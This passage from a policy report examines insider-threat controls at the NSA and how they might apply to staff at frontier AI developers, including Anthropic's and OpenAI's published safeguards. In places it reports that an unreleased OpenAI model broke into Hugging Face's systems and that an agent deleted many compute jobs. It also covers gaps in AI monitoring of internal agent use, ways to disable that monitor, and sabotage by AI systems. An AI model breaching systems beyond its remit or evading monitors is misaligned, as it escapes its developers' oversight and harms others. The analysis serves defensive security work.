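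An undercover agent then posed as that government's representative. Cameras at the agency filmed Laatsch copying information onto a notepad, tearing off the pages and stuffing them into his socks. On May 1 he left a thumb drive with nine typed documents in a park, and the FBI collected it. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*, the investigation began with a tip. Laatsch pleaded guilty in August 2026, and a judge will sentence him in January 2027.

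Laatsch was exceptionally well placed to know what the monitoring would miss. He apparently typed up his notes outside the office. If so, he never connected the thumb drive to one of the agency's computers, and neither blocking USB ports nor requiring a second person at every transfer would have stopped him. The cameras did record him, but only after the FBI had a reason to look.

Dalke worked at the NSA for under a month in the summer of 2022. He printed classified documents and offered them to an undercover FBI agent he believed was working for Russia. The FBI arrested him that September, and a judge later sentenced him to almost 22 years in prison. Dalke had told the agent that he owed $237,000. If that was true, the NSA hired him despite a debt that a background check should have found.

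Monitoring software can't record what somebody remembers, so a leaker doesn't always need documents. David Slater, a civilian employee, attended briefings on the war in Ukraine at US Strategic Command, and in early 2022 he passed on details through a foreign dating site (AFOSI's *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*).

Notes and printouts limit how much a person can take. Someone who copies 20 words a minute fills about 32 pages in an eight-hour day. The CIA estimated that its Vault 7 loss was equivalent to at least 11.6 million pages, which would take that person about 1,450 years to copy. A control that forces thieves to copy by hand is therefore very useful, even if it doesn't stop any of them from stealing.

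It is unclear how far the controls limited the amount that later leakers took. Winner wanted to release one report, and Brinksman allegedly wanted material for particular articles, so they might have taken no more from an unprotected network. Even a few pages can do serious harm, as Lemma's did if the FBI is right that Ethiopian forces used them in military operations.

### Why the cases can't settle the question

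Leaks that the reforms prevented don't appear in court records. If an administrator gives up because the USB ports are closed, or never tries because he expects monitoring to catch him, there is nothing to prosecute. Agencies could publish how many transfers a second person refused, but they don't seem to have done so.

The known total also excludes thefts that nobody has found, so better detection makes it misleading. Suppose that ten insiders stole files in the decade before the reforms and the government caught two. If the reforms halved the number of thieves to five in the next decade but raised the share caught to 80 per cent, the government would catch four, and known cases would double even though there were fewer thieves.

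Counts of thefts are least complete for recent years. Martin took files for about two decades before anyone noticed, and Pho for five years. A theft that began in 2022 could go unnoticed for as long as Martin's and not appear in any count until the 2040s.

Serious thefts are also too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. Suppose agencies suffered one very large theft every five years on average before the reforms. The chance of a decade with none would be about 14 per cent if nothing had changed and about 37 per cent if the reforms had halved the rate. So even ten years without a large theft would be only weak evidence that the reforms worked, and the actual decade had at least one.

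No one could attribute any drop in leaks to a particular reform, because the NSA and the wider government were introducing several at once and conditions outside the agencies were also changing. Encrypted messaging made it easier to contact reporters. The government also prosecuted leakers more often, so court cases increased whether or not leaks did.

An agency could learn more by experiment. It could introduce a control at some sites a year before others, have trusted staff attempt the same harmless theft at both groups of sites during that year, and compare the detection rates. This would test detection directly, with as many trials as the agency wanted to run, but it would not show how many real thieves the control deterred.

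### Has the risk fallen?

Officials can reasonably argue that the reforms worked. The NSA described its progress in 2016 as good news, and no public case since then involves anyone who began after 2013 and took nearly as much from the agency as Snowden did. Winner took one report, and Dalke a handful of documents. The CIA's task force concluded that monitoring and better server records "could have deterred, detected, and possibly prevented" Schulte's theft. Officials also stress deterrence. After Laatsch's plea, Attorney General Todd Blanche warned leakers that "we will find you".

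In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that had almost certainly come from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. If an insider supplied them after 2013, the NSA suffered another major theft during its reforms. If outside hackers took them from an NSA operations server, the episode has little to do with insiders.

The Pentagon's own auditors concluded, in a passage that Schneier quoted, that Secure the Net "did not fully meet the intent of decreasing the risk of insider threats". The House committee reached a similar conclusion weeks later. In 2020 Wyden asked John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, what he was doing about the weaknesses the CIA had described three years earlier. Ratcliffe, who now runs the CIA, announced Brinksman's arrest in October 2026. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Government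 Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) carries his statement.

The critics are right that the reforms have not prevented small thefts. People with a clearance and a technical job have repeatedly reached documents they didn't need and walked out with them. The public record of the eleven cases includes no instance of monitoring software raising an alarm in time to keep the material inside the building. The FBI stopped Laatsch's thumb drive from reaching a foreign government because he had announced himself by email.

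The officials have the stronger argument about identifying leakers. In 2013 the NSA learned Snowden's name only days before he made it public. Four years later it needed only a copy of the report Winner leaked to narrow the suspects to six. The risk of being identified this way probably deters some people who expect their documents to be published, but it is much less of a threat to spies, who don't expect publication.

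The evidence on the scale of thefts leans toward the officials. The one confirmed bulk theft that began after 2013 took place on a network without monitoring or effective controls on removable media, and the thieves known to have started later took pages rather than terabytes. Good logging should also be most likely to reveal bulk thefts. But a single undiscovered theft like Schulte's would reverse the conclusion, and the CIA said in 2017 that it would not have noticed the loss of "the vast majority of data" on its mission systems.

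## How do frontier AI developers restrict their own privileged staff?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also have to trust some staff with critical files. Anthropic and OpenAI both say a second person must approve access to the most valuable ones. But Anthropic does not claim that its security would stop a dishonest employee who is allowed to request that access, and OpenAI has not said how capable an insider its controls are meant to stop.

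### What an insider could take or change

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and needs only computers to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into.

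Training methods and architectures are harder to guard than weights. RAND pointed out that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and that many more people need to know it. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a thief has to move them over a network or on a drive.

An insider can also misuse an unreleased model without taking anything. Developers use classifiers, smaller programs that block requests for help with things like biological weapons. Staff often need to work without these classifiers, and someone with the right access could turn them off for an accomplice or tamper with the model's training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, mentions less restricted internal tools and unauthorized changes to models. Tampering may be harder to notice than theft because it doesn't require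 a large transfer of data.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. It then described five levels of security for model weights, according to the attackers each should stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. cybercrime groups and insiders
4. ordinary operations by the world's most capable hacking organizations, mainly those of states
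5. the same organizations' highest-priority operations

RAND advised developers to keep all copies of their model weights on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access to the weights. Everyone else would use the weights through an interface that prevents copying. RAND also recommended a formal insider threat program.

The RAND security levels are now commonly cited. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, recommends a RAND level for each dangerous capability, up to level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are targets, so they don't show that Google has reached those levels.

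Anthropic's current protections, called ASL-3 on its own scale of AI Safety Levels, do not correspond to RAND's third level. RAND meant that level to withstand insiders, whereas ASL-3 does not cover the insiders with the best access.

Anthropic has since stopped writing lists of required controls for future models because it found them too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that particular attackers would not succeed. This is more flexible, but outsiders can check an argument less easily than a list. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, writing that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good assessment.

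### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, published in July 2023, recommended that nobody at an AI developer have permanent access to critical systems. When Anthropic reported on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it described how this works for model weights:

1. An employee logs in with a physical security key.
2. He gives a reason for needing the weights.
3. A second person approves the request.
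4. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

This is a form of the two-person rule, but the second person seems to approve a period of access rather than each command, so an employee could still misuse the weights during that period.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours. A cap of 10 megabits per second would stretch that to more than 18 days, giving security staff much more time to notice. The cap would not stop someone who carries out a drive or takes a short description of a training method. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped to make them low enough that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult.

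Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable controls. Besides two-party approval and the data limits, they include letting only approved software run on employees' devices and requiring privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. The hourly requirement would probably have closed the session that Joshua Schulte left open at the CIA before he lost his administrator rights. The list omits employee vetting and the number of people who can request the weights.

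Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August, again listed ten controls but redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's account of the document. Anthropic has a good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but the result resembles the NSA's censored audits because the public knows which controls exist but not their limits.

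Anthropic also uses AI to review what its models do for its own staff. Coverage was patchy in August, when one monitor checked 25 per cent of the more consequential actions taken through common coding tools but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which models used tools. The commentator describes an employee, whose use of AI the company did not log, giving an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. A secondary agent then deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm this without a record.

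At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An employee who does so on purpose is harder to stop, since he may also know how to avoid the monitor. Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that there were simple ways to disable it.

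### Plans that reach the chief executive

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole AI industry are much stricter on insiders than its plans for itself. The recommendations apply once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or causes a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. At that point, Anthropic writes, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

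That aim is more ambitious than most of the NSA's reforms, which focused on administrators and other privileged users. It accounts for the fact that a chief executive can order staff to make an exception. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unless other developers do too.

In its public roadmap, updated on October 19, 2026, Anthropic set a target of January 1, 2027 for reaching what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. The company would keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders, including both people and AI systems. Anthropic describes its roadmap targets as public goals rather than hard commitments. The NSA had a similar aim in 2017, that no system administrator should be able to act unobserved.

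Anthropic has also looked into running its most important work on isolated networks. In May it doubted that this was feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run finished models in isolation in the near future. It had not focused on the physical security such a network would need.

Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but it doesn't expect to finish its broadest set of security improvements until July. If both dates hold, it would face the greater risk several months before the improvements were complete.

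Anthropic is also sharing less internally. Until July 2026, its policy was to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them a version with minimal redactions and requires that at least 200 employees see the full text. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the change. This is a small move from "need to share" back toward need-to-know. It has a drawback that the NSA's version did not, because Anthropic relies partly on employees to object if it misjudges a risk.

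### Who counts as an insider?

In May 2025, shortly before it activated the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders those protections had to stop. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was involved.

Anthropic classifies insiders as "sophisticated", regardless of skill, if they have continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A "basic" insider has neither. ASL-3 therefore covers a dishonest recruiter or accountant, but not a dishonest engineer whose job involves the weights. An equivalent NSA security standard would not have covered system administrators.

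Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. It thought that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help with weapons by tricking a released model than by stealing one, and that the few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. It also thought that the danger from AI systems able to do AI research came mainly from sabotage by the systems themselves. The first argument is reasonable for an attack that needs many users, but weaker for theft by a state or a rival, because one copy of the weights is enough.

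A public dispute followed over Anthropic's cloud providers, Amazon and Google, whose employees can physically reach the machines that process its weights. One critic argued that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage, and that this had to include espionage by its cloud providers. In his view, "insiders" could mean only Anthropic's own employees and perhaps its contractors. He thought a cloud provider's executives could probably steal the weights if they were willing to break the law, so Anthropic was probably not meeting its own standard.

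The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, but complained that the policy was unclear. He had assumed that the exclusion covered 50 to 100 people, but thought the number could be 2,000 to 3,000 if it included the cloud companies' staff.

An Anthropic employee replied that it was natural to treat people with authorized access as one category, wherever they worked, because they pose similar problems. He later explained that he had understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people authorized to access the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the policy referred to systems that process them. On his reading, ASL-3 still required Anthropic to stop a data center worker who could touch the machines but was not authorized to access the weights. He believed Anthropic's protections were good enough to do this, but said he did not know every detail.

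Another participant defended the cloud companies, pointing out that Amazon had designed its servers so that no employee could read customers' data and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access to machines have a long record of breaking into them.

The critic was right about the wording, because a policy covering people with access to "systems that process model weights" applies to a different group from one covering people with authorized access to the weights. A company should know which group it means. The exchange did not establish whether a cloud employee could steal the weights, and finding out would require a test on the actual machines. Anthropic used the same phrase to define sophisticated insiders in its February 2026 Risk Report, but did not specify there whether a cloud provider's staff could be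 insiders.

According to one commentator, Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet withstand sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers.

### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI gives fewer details. On May 28, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit recent laws. According to the framework, OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, multi-party approval and detailed logs. It also screens and trains employees and contractors, and monitors its internal systems for unusual activity.

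OpenAI does not explain what the screening covers or whether it is repeated. A single check at hiring would leave the gap that continuous evaluation was meant to close. The document also doesn't give the number of people who can access the weights or describe what an approver sees.

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, leaves decisions on safeguards to the company's leaders, with oversight from a board committee. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, criticized OpenAI for not discussing which attackers it planned to withstand. It suggested adding a principle that downloading the model weights should be very hard even for staff.

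OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had redrawn its network boundaries so that a single compromised program could not open a route to the internet or to internal networks. OpenAI made this change because of its models' behavior, but it should also make it harder for an employee to send weights out through an ordinary research job.

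### Promises, practices and outside checks

The statements above differ in how much weight they can bear.

| Control on staff | What kind of statement it is | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a second person approves access to weights | Existing practice | Auditors reviewed the early design of the ASL-3 controls |
| Anthropic: limits on outbound data | Existing practice, preliminary in 2025 | The same review of the early design |
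| Anthropic: AI monitoring of internal AI use | Existing practice with gaps | A specialist tried to defeat it for three weeks |
| Anthropic: central records of all critical AI development | Goal for January 2027 | Planned, through outside review of Risk Reports that cover the records |
| Anthropic: controls on staff up to the chief executive | Recommendation to the industry | None described |
| OpenAI: multi-party approval, screening and monitoring | Existing practice | General security audits and certification |

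The specialist in the third row worked for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and tested Anthropic's monitoring in February and March 2026. The test found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. This is the most informative check in the table because the tester tried to beat the control.

General security audits are less informative. Both companies cite SOC 2 Type II, an audit in which an accounting firm tests whether a company's stated controls operated over a period of months. The company largely chooses which controls to describe, and it usually shares the detailed results only with customers who agree to keep them confidential. The audit can confirm that approvers signed every request, but it may not test whether they would refuse a bad one.

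Anthropic also plans to commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but that review won't assess how well the procedures work. The company requires a fuller outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of any Risk Report, though the results may stay private.

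### Engineers, contractors and a missing log

The best-documented insider theft from an AI developer involved technology for training models rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers for about a year from May 2022, while he was secretly involved with technology companies in China. According to prosecutors, he pasted material into the notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. They also said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make him appear to be at work while he was in China. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

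Ding's method resembles that of Aurelio Perez-Lugones, who allegedly pasted classified screenshots into a file with an innocent name. Software that detects transfers of known files may miss their contents when someone copies them into a new file. A limit on outbound data would not have stopped Ding either, because documents are tiny compared with model weights.

In August 2025 the AI company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential information about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. The allegation points to a motive for taking information that matters less at the NSA. AI researchers often move between direct competitors, and what they know is valuable to their next employer.

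In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labeling firms, which supply human judgments for training, had found a flaw in a data collection platform. They had used it to obtain an API key, a password that lets a program use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and says nobody took weights or customer data.

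Bloomberg had earlier reported that a group gained access to Mythos by guessing its online location, according to TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*. The group used information from a breach at Mercor, an AI training company, and access that one member had through contract work. Bloomberg's and Anthropic's accounts may describe the same incident, but the methods differ and Anthropic's report does not clearly connect them.

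A more serious lapse came to light during the same investigation period. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from these vendors without the classifiers that block dangerous biology content. Around 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, exchanged about 133 million messages with its models. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

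There is no sign that anyone did this deliberately. But the incident shows how an insider could disable a safeguard and its alarm with one change, and how long both might stay off. Anthropic could check afterward only because it had kept the conversations themselves.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law does not prescribe specific controls, so a company can comply with a fairly general description. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to give staff a way to report anonymously.

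The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. It is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and must include insiders. The code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably get, access to unreleased weights, and for training staff to recognize and report insider threats.

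OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet both sets of rules, and its list of security controls closely follows the code's headings, which may explain why the list is so general. The public document summarizes the framework the company maintains for the code, so European regulators may know more about OpenAI's controls on staff than the public does.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, which is hard to reconcile with a code that expects companies to plan for insiders. The company can answer that the standard is voluntary and that it addresses its legal duties in separate documents. A regulator would still have reason to ask what protects the weights from the engineers who work on them.

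## Which of these measures would work at an AI developer?

Engineers who handle model weights are in much the same position as the NSA's system administrators, because their work gives them access that a thief would want. But weights are very different from the files Snowden took, mostly in ways that help the defender. A developer can copy several of the NSA's measures almost unchanged if it applies them to the few people and systems that can reach the weights.

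A single page can expose a secret program. Reality Winner mailed one report, and Nathan Laatsch copied secrets onto a notepad. Model weights are a handful of enormous files, and a model with large parts missing doesn't work, so a thief has to copy nearly all of it, which can't be done by hand. The NSA also had to let thousands of people read its documents because analysts needed them, but RAND observed that most uses of model weights don't require full permission to read the files.

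### Two terabytes at one megabyte per second

A cap on outgoing data is unusually useful for protecting model weights because they are so large. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) contrasted weights with a dissident's emails or a company's source code, which are much smaller. He argued that a low enough cap might protect the weights even if an attacker had taken over every server that runs the model.

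If transfers were capped at 1 megabyte per second, copying the weights of the same hypothetical 2-terabyte model would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. If the company's monitoring had a 10 per cent chance of revealing the transfer on any one day, the chance over 23 days would be about 91 per cent. A thief with a fast connection would finish in hours and face that 10 per cent chance only once.

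A developer with customers can't set the cap on outgoing data as low as it likes, because the model's answers leave by the same route that stolen data would. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day. A cap just high enough to allow this would let a thief take 2 terabytes in two days. Compressing the text before it leaves makes a lower cap possible, and language models compress text well because they can predict the next word.

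| How the company sends 1 terabyte of text a day | Lowest workable cap | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 11.6 megabytes per second | 2 days |
| Compressed to 9 per cent | 1.0 megabyte per second | 22 days |
| Shortened and compressed to 3 per cent | 0.35 megabytes per second | 67 days |

The compression rates come from experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, who reached 9 per cent on real chatbot conversations. The 3 per cent figure is for answers to math and coding problems that the model had rewritten as briefly as it could, so customers would not get the original wording. The table also makes no allowance for busy hours. One reader of the post estimated the traffic at 1 to 10 terabytes a day for each data center. At 10 terabytes, even the 9 per cent rate would give the company only about two days.

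A thief who used the whole cap would cut off customers, and someone would notice. If he used 5 per cent of a cap of 1 megabyte per second, copying the weights would take more than a year. He could speed this up by compressing the weights or by copying different parts from several data centers at once. Smaller models also take less time to copy. A 100-gigabyte model would take 28 hours at the full cap, and Greenblatt later wrote that a trend toward smaller models had made his proposal somewhat less compelling.

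Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that a cap on outgoing data could cheaply force attackers to get past a data center's physical security, and 60 per cent for the weaker claim that it would be a useful line of defense. These are rough guesses, and he is not a security expert. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports that setting limits had another benefit, because it forced the company to learn how data was leaving its systems. The NSA could have benefited from similar pressure, since it was still finding its own networks in 2017.

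The cap doesn't stop an insider who leaves the weights in place and runs the model on the company's own computers without the usual monitoring. That is less harmful than theft because the company can still shut the model down.

### What fits in a short document

A good description of a training method might take up 50 kilobytes. At 1 megabyte per second, sending it out would take a twentieth of a second.

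*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines how developers can protect this kind of knowledge. It exists in code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads, and an employee can pass some of it on in a brief conversation or by letting someone see a screen. The report identifies 44 ways to attack it and concludes that it is harder to protect than weights, but that practical steps can reduce the risk substantially. It also concludes that most frontier developers may already be taking the basic steps.

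Training methods, like classified pages, are small, valuable even in part, and needed by many people, so the NSA's record is a discouraging precedent for protecting them. One of Schneier's readers, who said he had held a high clearance, recalled that people with similar clearances discussed their work over beer, which largely defeated the agency's compartments. AI researchers have friends at rival companies, so they have at least as much opportunity to talk.

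A developer should therefore restrict only the few methods whose loss would matter most and accept that the rest will spread. An organization with fewer secrets needs to trust fewer people with them. Another reader made the same argument about classified documents.

Theft is also only one reason rivals catch up. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) listed insiders among the ways Chinese companies could obtain American models and methods, but warned against assuming that Chinese progress is due only to theft.

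### Counting accounts and ending permanent access

The NSA claimed to have cut the number of its privileged users without knowing how many it had started with. An AI developer should count its privileged users before reducing their number, and should include both people who have access to the model weights and people who could give themselves access. The second group consists of people who can edit permissions, change the software that loads the model, or physically access the machines. Some of them will work for cloud providers or contractors, and some of the accounts will belong to programs.

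Listing who has access should be easier for an AI developer than it was for the NSA, because a young company has few decades-old systems and cloud platforms can list their own accounts. A small team could probably finish in weeks, though someone would have to keep the list current. The most likely mistake is missing people with indirect access. For example, a company might list the 40 people who can read the model weights but omit 200 engineers who can change the program that reads them.

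Alexander's target of cutting system administrators by 90 per cent is not worth copying. The right number of administrators depends on the work, and a company that announces a percentage before working out that number will be tempted to choose a starting count that makes the cut look bigger.

Once it has the list, the developer can remove permanent access. The NSA tried something similar in 2013 by making some privileged users reapply, but the number of privileged users gradually rose again. Permissions that expire automatically, which Anthropic already uses for its weights, don't depend on anyone remembering to repeat the cuts. The expiry also has to end open sessions, or a departing engineer could keep using one after losing permission, as Joshua Schulte did at the CIA.

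The main drawback of strict access controls is the time researchers would lose. If 300 researchers each lost ten minutes a day to access requests, the company would lose 50 hours of work daily, or about six full-time employees' work. Schneier made the general point in 2013 that narrow access can hamper an agile organization whose needs keep changing. So strict controls should cover the weights and the systems around them, while most code and experimental data stay easy to reach.

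People will ask for the longest and broadest permission available, and busy approvers will renew it out of habit. A monthly count of unused permissions would show managers where this is happening.

### A second person for exports and logs

Requiring two administrators to work together on all sensitive tasks would be wasteful at an AI developer, where most maintenance never touches the weights. Schneier warned that two-person control can double personnel costs. If only dangerous requests needed approval, reviewing 20 a week at 15 minutes each would take five hours.

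A developer should require approval for:

- copying weights out of the protected system
- changing who can read them
- raising the transfer cap
- turning off logs, monitoring or safety classifiers

The last item is relevant to Anthropic's lapse with its data vendors, where a second reviewer might have asked why one setting turned off both the classifiers and the record of what they would have flagged.

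The reviewer should see the exact action, work on a different team and be chosen at random. But random selection protects a small company less than it would the NSA. If one of ten qualified reviewers were an accomplice, each request from a dishonest engineer would have a one-in-ten chance of reaching that person, and the engineer could withdraw and resubmit it until it did. Security staff should therefore hear about withdrawn requests as well as refused ones.

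This control is most likely to fail just before a release, when an executive wants an export immediately and the reviewer doesn't want to delay it. Every company needs an emergency procedure that lets the work go ahead but alerts someone outside the team at once, so that nobody can use it to bypass the rule unnoticed.

### Monitoring the people who monitor

Laatsch worked in his agency's insider threat division, so a developer can't assume that its security staff are trustworthy. Security staff also know which alerts nobody reads, so a separate group, such as internal auditors who report to the board, should review how they use their access, working from logs that security staff can't alter.

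False alarms are easier to manage in a small group. If software wrongly flags each person on 1 per cent of working days, monitoring the 100 people who can request the weights would produce about one false alarm a day, which a single analyst could investigate properly. Monitoring 5,000 employees would produce about 50 a day.

AI research is irregular, and people sometimes move terabytes of data at night for good reasons. But few of those transfers should contain weights or leave the company, so software can check those that do against the list of approved exports.

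Monitoring transfers won't reveal sabotage. Security Today's *CISA expands insider threat guidance* (2026) reports that new guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns of privileged insiders who poison training data or alter a model's parameters. A developer can detect later changes to approved parameters by recording their hash and comparing it with a new one before each use. This check won't detect bad data that entered before approval, so changes to training data also need a reviewer.

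A developer that records everything its researchers type will lose some of them to a rival that doesn't. Close monitoring is easier to justify for the systems that hold model weights than for everyone's email.

### Record checks without a government

Companies have little of the information that makes continuous vetting work. With an applicant's consent, they can buy criminal and credit records, but they can't search the intelligence agencies' clearance database or read a former employer's security file. Standards in this area are also unsettled. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the work of a group now drafting a standard for RAND's highest security level. The group has a team devoted to personnel security, but its draft, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, lists personnel vetting among its open questions.

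Money is a smaller obstacle. In 2013, Schneier put the government's cost for a top secret clearance at about $4,000. At that price, checking 200 people would cost $800,000, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

A developer should vet people before giving them access to the model weights, and repeat the vetting every year or two for that group only. It should not use polygraphs, which Schneier says don't work, or try to score the whole workforce. Even good vetting will miss an engineer with a clean record who has decided to join a competitor or come to think the company is dangerous. Managers who talk to their staff are more likely to notice such a change.

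One of Schneier's readers, who had worked under military reliability programs, said that someone with personal troubles could step away from sensitive work for a while without risking his job or pay. Companies could copy this directly. An engineer with large debts would then have a reason to tell his employer about them, rather than hide them for fear of a check that can only end in dismissal. Another reader suggested paying trusted people more, and Schneier agreed. Higher pay would help against bribery, but not much against a rival that can offer even more.

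### Who decides that a measure is finished?

The NSA declared initiatives complete too early, and later let the officials responsible for the work measure their own progress. Before starting work on a control, an AI developer should write down what evidence an outsider would need to see to confirm that it is complete, and should not call it complete until an outsider has seen that evidence.

A trusted employee could test the transfer cap by trying to send out a 2-terabyte file of random numbers without warning the monitoring team. The cap passes if it blocks the transfer, and the monitoring passes if someone responds within, say, two days. The outsider could test expiring permissions by picking twenty people who have left a project and checking whether their accounts can still access it. These tests take a specialist a few weeks, plus the engineers' time to fix any problems they reveal.

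Companies will be tempted to limit the tester to systems they already trust, and to keep citing a passed test long after the systems have changed. It would help to let the tester choose the targets, repeat the test every year and send the results straight to the board. The public would still have to trust a summary, because a full report would help thieves.

### Secure rooms and locked-down laptops

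Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, of Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, proposed that developers borrow physical security measures from government too. Outside auditors would examine models in secure rooms like those used for classified work, where visitors hand in their phones and bags, and guards and regular searches make it hard to carry data out. Inside, auditors could have full access to the model and study its inner workings, which they can't do if they can only send it questions. The developer wouldn't have to send them a copy, which it is understandably reluctant to do.

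Their milder proposal is a laptop that only displays a session on the company's servers and has no USB ports or printer connection. People can read the screen and type, but they can't copy files in bulk. The company can lock the laptop remotely if its user behaves strangely.

The two leaks that Volkov and colleagues cite are imperfect evidence for secure rooms. The French developer Mistral had given a model to another company, and an employee of that company leaked it in January 2024. Meta was giving LLaMA to selected researchers when the model appeared on the message board 4chan, a week after its announcement. Because both developers had handed over the weights themselves, a secure room would have prevented the leaks only if it had replaced the handover, but Mistral's partners wanted the model to build products.

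Cost is the other difficulty. Volkov and colleagues believed the rooms could easily be worth the money in cities with many AI researchers, but they had done no cost analysis and did not know whether working in one would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 per cent or by a factor of ten. With that much uncertainty, a company could not justify moving its whole research staff into such rooms. RAND also noted that customers expect models to be available online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate the computers that run them.

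Secure rooms in government have repeatedly failed to stop people from leaving with pages hidden in their socks, but 2 terabytes of model weights are too much to write down. This suggests that secure rooms are a good choice for auditors and for the few engineers who must work directly with the weights, but a poor way to protect training methods, which can be summarized in a few pages.

Locked-down laptops would suit many more people because they are less disruptive. The danger is a slow rollout like the one in Hawaii, during which Snowden obtained a full desktop computer. A developer that lets some people use ordinary machines during the rollout should know who has each one and when it will be replaced.

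### Rivals, lawyers and whistleblowers

NSA employees have few other places to do the same work, but AI researchers can easily move to a competitor. Several frontier developers are based in California, where courts generally won't enforce agreements that forbid such moves. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) describes a pattern in recent lawsuits, in which companies accuse employees of taking secrets in their last days, hiding the copying and moving straight to a rival.

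A developer should end access to the weights on the day someone resigns and review that person's recent transfers. For involuntary departures, the CISA guide recommends removing physical and remote access according to risk, recovering equipment and barring the person from entering the building without an escort. These steps are cheap, but they come too late if the employee copied the files before giving notice, which is another reason to avoid permanent access.

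At least on paper, the law also protects AI employees who want to report a danger less than it protects intelligence staff. An NSA employee can take classified evidence to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. An employee of a private company may have no one outside the company with a clear duty to listen. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but a worrying test result may not violate any law. The employee protections in California's SB 53 fill part of this gap.

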